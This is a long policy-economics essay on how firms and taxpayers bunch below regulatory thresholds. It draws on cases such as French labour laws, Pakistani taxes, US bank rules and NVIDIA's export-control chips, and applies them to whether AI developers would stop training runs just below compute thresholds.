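These elasticities depend on the smooth curve, and nobody can check the curve in the range where it matters most. In the invented example, 373 extra people at a kink implied an elasticity of 0.25 because the curve predicted 100 people per 1,000 of income. Suppose instead that, for some unrelated reason, 373 people per 1,000 of income would have earned just over 50,000. Then the same excess implies that people lowered their incomes by no more than 1,000, and the elasticity falls to 0.07.

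Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that if people's preferences can follow any distribution, neither the bunching at a kink or notch nor the entire distribution of taxable income is informative about the size of the elasticity. To estimate the elasticity, a researcher has to assume something about the people near the threshold, and fitting a smooth polynomial is one way to do so.

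Economists disagree about how much elasticity estimates depend on hidden assumptions about how people differ. McCallum and Seegert (2021) show that the usual estimates can be very sensitive to these assumptions, and offer methods that make them explicit. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They studied a kink that self-employed Norwegians face and found that even weak assumptions often narrowed the possible elasticities to a small range.

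A better remedy is to observe the same population under different rules. In the working paper that preceded their article, Blomquist and colleagues show that variation in the rules can identify the elasticity if people's preferences stay the same. The strongest studies of firms use this variation by comparing the years before and after a threshold took effect, or by looking at what happened when a government moved it.

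The critique is mostly about how far people moved, rather than whether they moved. If a cluster appears when a threshold does and disappears when lawmakers remove it, people almost certainly responded. For AI, a cluster just below 10^25 FLOP could be good evidence that developers avoid the threshold, but it would not establish whether they would otherwise have used 1.1 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the size of any overhang depends on that figure.

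### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including requirements to consult staff, share profits and do extra accounting. In the tax records, the number of firms peaks at 49 employees, drops sharply at 50 and stays low for larger firms.

Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate that the laws were as costly as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They added the regulations to an economic model in which better managers run larger firms, then fitted the model to data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

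In an earlier version of their paper, Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost to the whole economy at less than 1 percent of GDP if wages could fall, but more than 5 percent if they could not. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained, presumably because some of their larger competitors limited their growth and labour became cheaper.

Firms that hold back may also innovate less. For a firm with 45 employees, a successful new product could mean growing past 50, so regulatory costs would take up part of the profit. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate dips just below the threshold. Rising demand for a firm's products, which normally encourages innovation, also had less effect on firms there.

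In a working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the regulation lowers innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent. Four-fifths of the resulting welfare loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest from having fewer new firms and more small ones. The effect was confined to incremental improvements, since a breakthrough can be worth so much that the cost of crossing the threshold hardly matters. By analogy, an AI developer might keep a routine update below a compute threshold but ignore the threshold for a model it expects to be far ahead of its rivals, though this is only an inference from firms with a few dozen employees.

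However, many French firms that declare 49 employees may have more. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) finds that the peak at 49 appears in tax data, where employers state their own headcount, but not in social security data. It concludes that a large proportion of employers understate their size. Doing so in a tax document carries no substantial sanction and can allow a firm to ignore the labour laws altogether.

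This undermines estimates that assume the peak reflects firms' real behavior. If many of the firms at 49 employees did not give up any growth, the regulations cost the economy less than those estimates imply. Askenazy and colleagues also compared firms on either side of the threshold and followed firms over time, and their results suggest that the threshold has only limited effects on performance and growth.

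This is hard to reconcile with the findings on innovation, because a firm that can easily declare 49 employees has no need to forgo a new product. Perhaps some firms understate their headcount, while more honest or cautious ones do forgo new products. Any comparison based on declared size will also misclassify some larger firms as smaller ones.

### Real changes and paper changes

Pakistan's corporate tax offers a cleaner test of whether firms change their business or only their accounts. A chapter of Waseem's 2013 London School of Economics thesis, *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment*, written with four co-authors, studies a rule under which most companies paid 35 percent of their profits or 0.5 percent of their turnover, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when profits are 1.43 percent of turnover, so these companies paid tax on profits if their profit rate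 was above that level and on turnover otherwise.

The switch gave companies a strong reason to change what they reported and very little to change how much they produced. A company taxed on profits saves 35 rupees in tax for every 100 rupees of costs it invents. Once its reported profits fall to 1.43 percent of turnover, inventing more costs saves it nothing, so a company that cheats tends to stop at that rate.

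The threshold also differed between groups of companies and changed over time:

| Companies and years | Profit rate at the threshold | Excess (multiple of the predicted number of firms per bin) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tax rate, 2006, 2007 and 2009 | 1.43% | 4.44 |
| Lower tax rate for small new firms, same years | 2.5% | 2.00 |
| Standard tax rate, 2008, when the turnover tax did not apply | None | Close to zero |
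| Standard tax rate, 2010, after the turnover tax doubled | 2.86% | 2.05 |

The cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax, and moved in 2010, when the government doubled the rate. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the cluster. Real changes in production could explain the largest cluster only if output changed by 133 percent for every one percent change in the after-tax return, an implausibly large response. Waseem estimates that, if evasion was the cause, these companies hid an amount equal to about two-thirds of their taxable profits.

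People can also reclassify what they earn. Pakistan applied higher tax rates to anyone who got more than half their income from self-employment, and Kleven and Waseem found a cluster of people just below that share. Rules for counting AI training compute give developers similar options. For example, the EU guidelines leave the training of a parent model out of a model's total, so a developer could move work there.

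Some bunching reflects real changes in behavior rather than misreporting. Kleven and Waseem compared what wage earners declared with what their employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. Compute figures are mostly self-reported by developers, just as the headcounts in the French tax data are self-reported by firms. But an AI developer in the EU risks a large fine for a false figure, so it has more to lose than a French firm that leaves out a few employees.

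### Cars, banks and listed companies

Car makers, like AI developers, decide on a product's specifications before they sell it. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, introduced in 1978, penalises cars with low fuel economy, and Canada introduced a set of taxes and rebates in 2007. According to R&D World, the difference between 22.4 and 22.5 miles per gallon can change the tax on a car considerably under such rules.

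Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that manufacturers manipulated fuel-economy ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment under the Gas Guzzler Tax and on the labels that every car must carry. Because a small change to a car can be enough, these policies encourage manufacturers to make tiny improvements to cars that are almost at the threshold, but give them little reason to improve cars that are far from it. Chip makers under export controls also choose a product's performance in advance, and AI developers can choose the length of a training run.

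Banks cannot set their size so exactly, because it depends partly on what customers deposit and borrow, but they still bunch at thresholds. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made $10 billion in assets an important threshold. According to *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, a bank above it faces examinations by the consumer protection regulator, limits on the fees it earns from card payments, and annual stress tests.

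The post covers banks with assets between $9 billion and $11 billion in the five years before and after the act. The share of quarterly observations in the lower half of this range rose from 48 to 77 percent, according to The MReport, a mortgage industry magazine. There was no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion, where no threshold applied.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) extended the comparison to a second Dodd-Frank threshold, at $50 billion. Using 19 years of bank reports, they found bunching below both thresholds after the act but none before it. According to Columbia Business School, there was also no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern. In 2019, US regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with several others. Bunching below $50 billion then declined, and new clusters appeared below $100 billion and $250 billion.

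Alvero and colleagues then used the bunching to estimate the cost of the rules. The largest bank that shrinks to stay under the threshold must lose about as much profit by shrinking as it would by complying. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, they estimated the cost of the rules at 0.52 percent of average annual profit, which is substantial but well below what banks had claimed. AI developers' estimates of their compliance costs may also be too high, because developers, like banks, have an interest in lighter rules.

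*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and lending more slowly than other banks. Some of them may only have been waiting. Vincent Hui, a consultant who spoke to The MReport, thought banks were delaying the crossing until they had prepared for the added costs. A developer could likewise stay below a compute threshold for one model while it builds up the staff and procedures it needs for the next.

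Many disclosure rules for US companies depend on their public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found significant bunching below all three major thresholds they examined. They could compare the distribution of company sizes with that of the years before each rule, so they did not have to rely on a smooth curve. In the working paper, they estimated the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of the median public company's market value. Yet they found that rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of public companies.

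Columbia Business School notes that companies can hold their float down by, for example, changing how much they borrow relative to the shares they issue. That also costs money, and outsiders can't see how much, so it is risky to infer the cost of a rule from the bunching alone. At one threshold, a float of $75 million, modest bunching appeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on audits and corporate governance, but it had almost vanished by 2010. Companies may have found that the rules cost less than they feared, or that staying small cost more.

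### When bunching is large

Bunching is sharpest when people can control the quantity precisely. In the Pakistani data, the self-employed bunched more than wage earners mainly because they faced fewer obstacles, not because they cared more about tax. American taxpayers who itemized their deductions, and so could adjust them, bunched more than those who took the standard deduction. Even at the first kink, though, Saez found a broad hump rather than a spike, since few people can set their income to the dollar. An AI developer can choose the number of training tokens almost exactly, but it has less control over the final compute total under the EU rules, because later updates to the model also count.

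The size of the jump in cost also matters. Kleven and Waseem found stronger bunching at 125,000 rupees, where the tax rate on all income rose by one percentage point, than at 110,000, where it rose by half a point. In 2008 Pakistan gave wage earners the choice of an alternative tax schedule, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and any new bunching at the kinks was too small to distinguish from chance. For an AI developer, the jump is the cost of the additional duties minus what it would have spent on safety testing and security anyway.

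Even a strong response can be impossible to detect when few people or firms are near the threshold. If a smooth curve predicts 500 taxpayers in the band just below a threshold and there are 700, the excess is 40 percent and chance is not a plausible explanation. If the curve predicts five firms and there are seven, the excess is also 40 percent, but chance alone would produce seven or more about a quarter of the time. Only tens of AI models are near 10^25 FLOP, so a test would detect bunching among them only if a large share of developers respond to the threshold.

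Finally, adjusting has to be easy, which includes learning about the rule and working out how to respond. Pakistanis who had filed tax returns before were less likely to end up in a dominated region, while those who had already made that mistake were more likely to repeat it. In the United States, bunching where tax begins was much stronger in 1994 than in 1988, the first year the tax reform fully applied. Reported figures can change much faster. In June 2010, Pakistan announced a higher tax on business partnerships and applied it to the tax year that was about to end. Waseem found that partnerships that continued to file reported less than half the earnings they would otherwise have declared, although most of the year's business was already done.

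AI companies have lawyers and engineers who follow new rules closely, so they should adapt faster than most taxpayers. But the Commission has been able to fine them only since August 2026. If developers have not bunched so far, they may start once they see how the Commission enforces the rules.

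## Have chip makers designed products to fall just under a computing limit?

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has repeatedly designed chips to stay below a legal limit. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for selling chips to China if their performance reached certain levels. NVIDIA made versions for Chinese customers that stayed below those levels, and did the same when the government changed the limits a year later. This is the closest precedent in computing for a developer shrinking a training run to avoid a legal threshold, although the chip limits apply to speed rather than to a total number of operations.

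### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Under its rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of these values:

- a processing performance of 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and
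- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), added up over all the chip's connections except those to its working memory.

The bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement came close to a ban on most sales. The transfer rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and chips with slow connections spend more time waiting.

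NVIDIA's datasheet for the A100 lists a speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The chip's processing performance is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 percent above the limit. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, carries 600 GB/s, and the A100's link to the rest of the server adds another 64 GB/s. The bureau probably set both limits with the A100 in mind, since they are so close to these figures.

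The version for China, the A800, differed only in its chip-to-chip transfer rate, which a Reuters report in The Express Tribune put at 400 GB/s. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second point was necessary because the rule also covered chips that users could program to reach 600 GB/s. The spokesperson said that production had begun in the third quarter, so by the end of October 2022 even if this meant NVIDIA's financial year. The company had some notice, since it had warned investors in September about being blocked from exporting, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*.

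NVIDIA then did the same with the H100, the A100's much faster successor. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from DeepSeek, which trained on the resulting H800, reports that NVIDIA cut the NVLink rate from 900 to 400 GB/s and also reduced 64-bit speed. Scientists need 64-bit arithmetic for simulations, but language models hardly use it. At 16 bits, the H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, so its processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H800 could keep that speed because a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both processing performance and transfer rate, so NVIDIA could reduce whichever its customers would miss less.

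DeepSeek's engineers then designed around the slower connections. They gave each server of eight H800s eight network cards to speed up traffic between servers. They also designed the model to send less data over the network. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 specialised parts, called experts, which are spread over eight servers. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, it would have to be sent over the network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, so it needed at most four transfers, and used NVLink to pass the token on within each server.

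This meant that up to 20 of the processing units on each chip handled communication during training instead of calculating. DeepSeek still trained a leading model on chips with less than half the H100's NVLink rate. The number of chips may have constrained DeepSeek more than their NVLink rate did. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but it deployed just over two thousand, which it attributes to "policy and regulatory constraints".

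### The 2023 revision

A year after the first rule, the bureau concluded that chips it did not restrict could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the transfer rate from the test. A processing performance of 4,800, now called total processing performance, was enough by itself to require a licence.

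The rule also introduced performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Without it, customers could have matched a restricted chip by buying more small ones. For example, a hypothetical chip with a performance of 1,800 on 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6 and needs a licence under the new rule. With the same performance on 600 square millimetres, its density would be 3 and it would not need a licence. A maker therefore has to use more silicon for the same performance to stay outside the controls, which makes the chip more expensive to produce.

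Removing the transfer-rate criterion was enough to capture the A800 and H800, since both already exceeded 4,800, although officials said the density threshold would capture them, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. Density made more difference for small chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, was surprised that the rule blocked NVIDIA's L4, which it considered far less powerful than anything even advocates of strict controls wanted to restrict.

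For chips intended for datacentres, the rule created three levels:

- **Licence required, with denial presumed for China:** a performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Notification before export:** a performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a performance of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The government had 25 days to review the notification and could refuse.
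- **No licence or notification under this rule:** anything lower.

The rule covered chips that were neither designed nor marketed for datacentres, such as those for gaming computers, only at 4,800 or above. Makers of such chips could also use the notification route above that level.

### The H20 and the RTX 4090D

The bureau published the rule on 25 October 2023. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, NVIDIA had samples of three new datacentre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, by 9 November and planned to start mass production within a month. They describe the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* notes that this time NVIDIA had to reduce processing performance as well as the connections between chips.

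TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second, which appears to be the 8-bit figure. That makes the total processing performance 296 × 8 = 2,368, only 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. At that performance, the chip also needs a density below 3.2, so it must have more than 2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740 square millimetres of silicon. The speed is second-hand. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a would-be buyer asked for the official datasheet and was only advised to contact the sales team.

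The RTX 4090, a gaming chip, also exceeded 4,800, and NVIDIA replaced it in China with the slower RTX 4090D. The table compares each chip with the limits that applied when NVIDIA designed it or, for the A100 and H100, with the limits that led NVIDIA to make Chinese versions of them. The transfer rates include the link to the rest of the server, and the figures for the A800 and H800 are based on the assumption that NVIDIA left their processing speed unchanged.

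| Chip | Limits | Chip's values | Needed a licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | 4,992 and 664 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | 4,992 and 464 GB/s | Not until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | 15,824 and 1,028 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | 15,824 and 528 GB/s | Not until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,400, and a density of 3.2 (2023) | 2,368, and a density below 3.2 | Not under the 2023 rule |
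| RTX 4090D | 4,800 (2023, outside datacentres) | Below 4,800 | Not under the 2023 rule |

The H20 has less than half the H100's processing speed, but it is still useful for running large language models. Patel and colleagues calculated that one of the new chips, which their headline identifies as the H20, would run these models over 20 percent faster than the H100. When a model generates text, how fast a chip can read its memory often matters more than its peak processing speed, and neither of the 2023 limits covered memory.

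AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, designed the MI309, a less powerful version of its MI300 chip, for China, but it was still too powerful to be sold there without a licence, according to TechPowerUp.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, even though the chip met the published limits. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the more powerful H200, with a 25 percent surcharge. The server maker Lenovo lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is a total processing performance of 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's performance. (TechInsights puts the H200 at 13 times the H20, but its H200 figure includes a technique for skipping zeros that doubles the nominal speed.) By the start of 2026, the numerical limits therefore did not alone determine which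 chips could be sold in China.

### How similar is a training run?

The chip case shows cause much more clearly than most of the evidence on taxpayers and firms. NVIDIA sold the A100 and H100 elsewhere, so nobody has to estimate what it would have sold in China without the limits. It produced versions for China within months of each rule, and it explained the A800 by referring to the government's test. But nearly all the examples come from one company, so they show that a sophisticated firm will design to a computing limit when the incentive is strong enough, but not how many AI developers would do the same.

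NVIDIA had a very strong incentive to stay under the limit. China and Hong Kong accounted for $17.1 billion of its revenue in its 2025 financial year, about 13 percent of the total, according to Quartz. A chip above the limit could lose that market altogether. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can still sell it in the EU if it meets the additional duties. It would make sense to give up some performance to keep a market, but not to avoid a few evaluations and reports.

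NVIDIA also gave up less by staying under the limit than an AI developer would. It could sell the H800 in China and the H100 in the rest of the world, so the limit made its product worse in only one market. A developer that stops training its main model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP has a weaker model in every market. It could come closer to what NVIDIA did by training a smaller model for the EU and offering the larger one only elsewhere, but it would then have to pay for two training runs and support two products.

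The 2023 notification level is a closer match for the EU rules, and NVIDIA's behaviour suggests that even a procedural requirement can affect chip design. NVIDIA could have built a datacentre chip with almost twice the H20's performance and notified the government, provided it used enough silicon to keep the density below 5.92, but it chose to stay below 2,400. The RTX 4090 also qualified for the notification route, and SemiAnalysis expected the government to allow its sale, yet NVIDIA still made the 4090D. It may have feared a refusal. An AI developer that notifies the European Commission doesn't face that risk, because the Commission does not decide whether the model may go on sale. The comparison therefore probably still overstates the effect of the EU duties.

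Chip makers can also tell more precisely than AI developers whether they are under a limit. The 2022 rule used the highest speed that a chip's maker claimed in its own manual or brochure, so NVIDIA knew exactly which side of the limit a product was on and could safely stop 1.3 percent short. AI developers can only estimate their training compute, and later updates add to it, so even if they avoided the threshold as deliberately as NVIDIA did, their models would not fall just below it as precisely as the H20 does.

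NVIDIA set the A800's total transfer rate 23 percent below the limit and the H800's 12 percent below it. A search for models within a few percent of 10^25 FLOP could miss developers who left similar margins to stay under that threshold.

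## When does it pay an AI developer to stop below a threshold?

A developer near a threshold has to weigh the cost of complying with the duties that apply above it against the value of the training it would give up by stopping below it. A short calculation shows how far above the threshold its planned compute can be before stopping below no longer pays. The result is only illustrative, because some of the figures are missing and it depends on how quickly the returns to compute diminish.

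### The notch model

Suppose a developer that trains a model with C operations earns A × √C, where A reflects how much customers will pay. Quadrupling the compute then doubles the revenue. Each operation costs p, so the training run costs p × C. If C exceeds the threshold T, the developer also pays a fixed amount F to meet the added duties.

- Without the rule, the developer adds compute until the next operation earns only what it costs. This happens at C*, where √C* = A/(2p).
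- Its revenue there is A√C* = 2pC*, and the run costs pC*, so its profit is pC*.
- If it stops at T instead, its profit is 2p√(C* × T) − pT.
- Stopping therefore costs it pC* − 2p√(C* × T) + pT, which equals p(√C* − √T)².

The developer stops at T if this loss is smaller than F. Dividing both sides by pT, the cost of a run exactly as large as the threshold, and rearranging gives

C*/T < (1 + √(F/pT))²

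If F is 10 percent of the cost of a threshold-sized run, the right-hand side is (1 + 0.316)², or 1.73. At the EU threshold, a developer that wanted 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would stop at 10^25, while one that wanted 1.8 × 10^25 would train as planned and pay to comply.

Even a small F makes stopping worthwhile for some developers, because the last operations in a run earn barely more than they cost. A developer that wanted to use 1.1 times the threshold loses only 0.24 percent of pT, the cost of a threshold-sized run, by stopping at the threshold. The loss grows quickly as the desired run gets larger, and for a developer that wanted 50 times the threshold, F would have to be about 37 times pT to make stopping worthwhile.

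The same cost F has less effect at a higher threshold. If F is 10 percent of the cost of a run at 10^25 FLOP, it is only 1 percent of the cost of a run at 10^26. Stopping below the threshold then pays for developers that wanted to use up to 1.21 times the threshold, compared with up to 1.73 times at 10^25.

The square root is a convenient guess, so the table compares it with two other curves. Doubling compute raises revenue by 41 percent with the square root and by 68 percent with C^0.75. With logarithmic returns, each doubling adds the same amount of revenue. The first three rows give the largest run, as a multiple of T, that a developer would give up to avoid the duties.

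| | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | C^0.75 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| F is 1% of pT | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| F is 10% of pT | 1.48 | 1.73 | 2.14 |
| F equals pT | 2.72 | 4.00 | 6.35 |
| F needed to stop a developer that wanted 50 × T | 147 × pT | 37 × pT | 14 × pT |

When returns diminish slowly, the operations a developer gives up by stopping below the threshold would have been worth only a little more than they cost, so more developers stop there. The numbers vary considerably across the three curves, but on all of them a modest F affects only developers whose planned compute was already close to the threshold.

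### What a run of 10^25 operations costs

Rental prices give the simplest estimate of pT. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour for an NVIDIA H100. At half of peak speed, 10^25 FLOP would take 5.6 million chip-hours and cost between $8 million and $39 million. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for blocks of chips reserved and paid for in advance, which would put the cost at about $34 million. If the chips ran at 20 percent of peak speed, these costs would be two and a half times as high.

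Other estimates are roughly similar. Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million is at the bottom of the range. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost at "tens of millions of Euros". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", according to the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If "a few" means three, that is about $8 million per 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores and considers the estimate imprecise.

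A range of $10 million to $30 million therefore seems reasonable. It excludes staff, who are a large part of a model's total cost. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimate that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The range excludes staff because p is the cost of one more operation, and a developer that trims its final run by a fifth still needs nearly the same researchers.

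### What the duties cost

There seems to be no sound estimate of what the systemic-risk duties cost. Two figures that circulate, 17 percent of total expense and €400,000, appear in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026). Both refer to AI systems (finished applications), which the AI Act regulates separately from general-purpose models.

The closest estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that the think tank published during the final negotiations on the Act. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it arrives at about €980,000:

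- about €483,000 for five employees to spend four months on extra internal evaluations, at San Francisco salaries,
- about €138,000 for external evaluations, assuming that half of all models fail the first time and need a second round, and
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

The memo puts the total at 0.42 percent of the investment in such a model, and at 0.07 percent for a model of 10^26 FLOP. These percentages are too low for the notch model, because The Future Society counts the full price of the chips and a year of salaries as investment in a single AI model, even though the developer can reuse the chips for its next one. Counted this way, the investment is €234 million at 10^25 FLOP.

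The €360,000 should also be subtracted, because The Future Society took it from an estimate for high-risk AI systems. Most providers have to write documentation below 10^25 FLOP anyway. That leaves about €621,000, or $670,000 at the memo's exchange rate, which is 2 percent of a $30 million run or 7 percent of a $10 million run. With square-root returns, developers would stop at the threshold if they otherwise wanted to use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the $30 million case, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the $10 million case.

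The Future Society's estimate is a weak basis for a conclusion. The organization priced a draft from the European Parliament, not the final Act, and was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to present the costs as small. It also assumed generous salaries and noted that developers already do some of what the draft required. But the estimate leaves out the cost of protecting the model against theft, tracking incidents and reassessing risks for as long as the model is on sale. If the true cost were ten times higher, the limit would rise to between 2.2 and 3.3 × 10^25.

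Because F is so uncertain, it helps to work backwards from the formula and calculate how much the duties would have to cost for a given developer to stop at 10^25.

| Run the developer wanted | Duties must cost more than, if pT is $10 million | Duties must cost more than, if pT is $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^25 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | $1.7 million | $5.1 million |
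| 3 × 10^25 | $5.4 million | $16 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | $15 million | $46 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | $370 million | $1.1 billion |

The EU threshold should have almost no effect on the size of the largest training runs, because it is hard to imagine its duties costing hundreds of millions of dollars per model. The leading developers could also afford far more than The Future Society's estimate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Only developers that would otherwise train with between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP might stop below the threshold.

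The only official estimate of the compliance work at 10^26 FLOP is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department never finalised. The department expected the rule to require 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this among 15 companies, the most that the department thought the rule might cover, which gives 333 hours each. At $100 an hour, roughly the wage for lawyers in a Californian estimate that he cites, that is about $33,000 a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs perhaps $100 million to $300 million, so only a developer that wanted to exceed the threshold by less than 0.04 percent would have stopped short.

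Industry groups told the department that its cost estimate was far too low. The highest figure Rinehart reports is $815,500 a year, from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Even at that cost, stopping below the threshold would pay only for developers that otherwise wanted to train with up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

There seems to be no estimate of this kind, even a rough one, for the state laws that replaced the federal rule. Their penalties of at most $3 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), are small compared with the cost of a training run. New York's law also allows a cheaper way to avoid its duties than trimming a run. A company that only licenses or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance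 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it can offer customers a very large model without taking on these duties.

### What the model leaves out

F includes both the one-time cost of hiring a safety team and securing the servers, and the cost of evaluating each AI model. Suppose the set-up costs $5 million, each evaluation costs $600,000, and a training run at the threshold costs $10 million. A developer that expects to cross the threshold only once would stop below it if the run it wanted was no larger than 3.1 times T. That limit falls to 2.0 times T if the developer can spread the set-up cost over five models, and to 1.6 times T once it has paid for the set-up. Stopping below the threshold should therefore be most common among developers that have never crossed it and don't expect to do so often.

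A late release could cost a developer more than the evaluations. If a model would sell for a year before a newer one replaced it, and the duties delayed its release by a month, the developer would lose a twelfth of the revenue. Adding this loss to the $670,000 would raise the limit to about three times T, whether a threshold-sized run costs $10 million or $30 million. But the EU rules don't require a developer to wait for approval, and it can do much of the testing while it is still refining the model. Whether the rules delay releases in practice is probably the most important unknown about F.

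A developer that crosses the threshold has more duties that it could be fined for breaching. If this adds a 2 percent chance of a €15 million fine, the expected cost is €300,000, about half the cost of the evaluations. But stopping just below the threshold also carries legal risk, because a developer that undercounts its compute could exceed 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission.

Because compute estimates are uncertain and later updates count toward the threshold, a developer might have to leave a safety margin and stop at, say, 80 percent of it. Cutting a fifth of the run costs a developer that wanted to go just over the line 1.1 percent of pT. If F is 1 percent of pT, stopping no longer pays even for that developer, so a notch this small may produce no bunching. If F is 2 to 7 percent of pT, the largest planned run for which stopping pays is 1.1 to 1.3 times the threshold, compared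 with 1.3 to 1.6 times without the margin.

**The Commission's discretion.** Stopping short saves the developer less if the Commission might designate its model anyway, or might accept a rebuttal if the model crosses the threshold. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance, with designation imposing the full cost F and an accepted rebuttal removing it. Stopping then saves 60 percent of F on average. With F at 10 percent of pT, the limit drops from 1.73 to 1.55.

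**Changes in the threshold.** Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. A developer that expects this to happen within a year could postpone its larger run and lose only a year of the additional revenue. It could also cross now and hope that the duties lapse when the threshold rises. The larger the share of compliance costs that comes before release, the more attractive waiting is. Erben and colleagues warn that if regulators review the threshold on fixed dates, providers may time their development around them.

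**Changes in the price of compute.** Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. In the notch model, halving the price of an operation quadruples the size of the training run a developer wants. A developer that wanted a run 1.5 times the threshold but stopped below it would soon want one 6 times the threshold, and would cross it. A smaller developer that had wanted 0.4 times the threshold would now want 1.6 times, and might stop below it. If prices kept falling at this rate, a fixed threshold would hold back each developer for a few years at most. But rental prices don't always fall. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı finds that the median price for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026.

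With square-root returns, a slightly worse model earns slightly less. But if customers flock to the best model, a developer that falls just behind a rival could lose much more revenue. Large runs may also impress investors and potential employees. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Anthropic probably would not have volunteered its plans for bigger models if it had been anxious to stay below 10^26.

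### Who expects developers to game the thresholds?

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses, has made the most direct prediction. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere's research arm, warns that developers could limit their training compute to stay below the thresholds and improve their models in other ways, such as cleaning the training data, having a model learn from the outputs of a stronger one, or letting it use outside tools.

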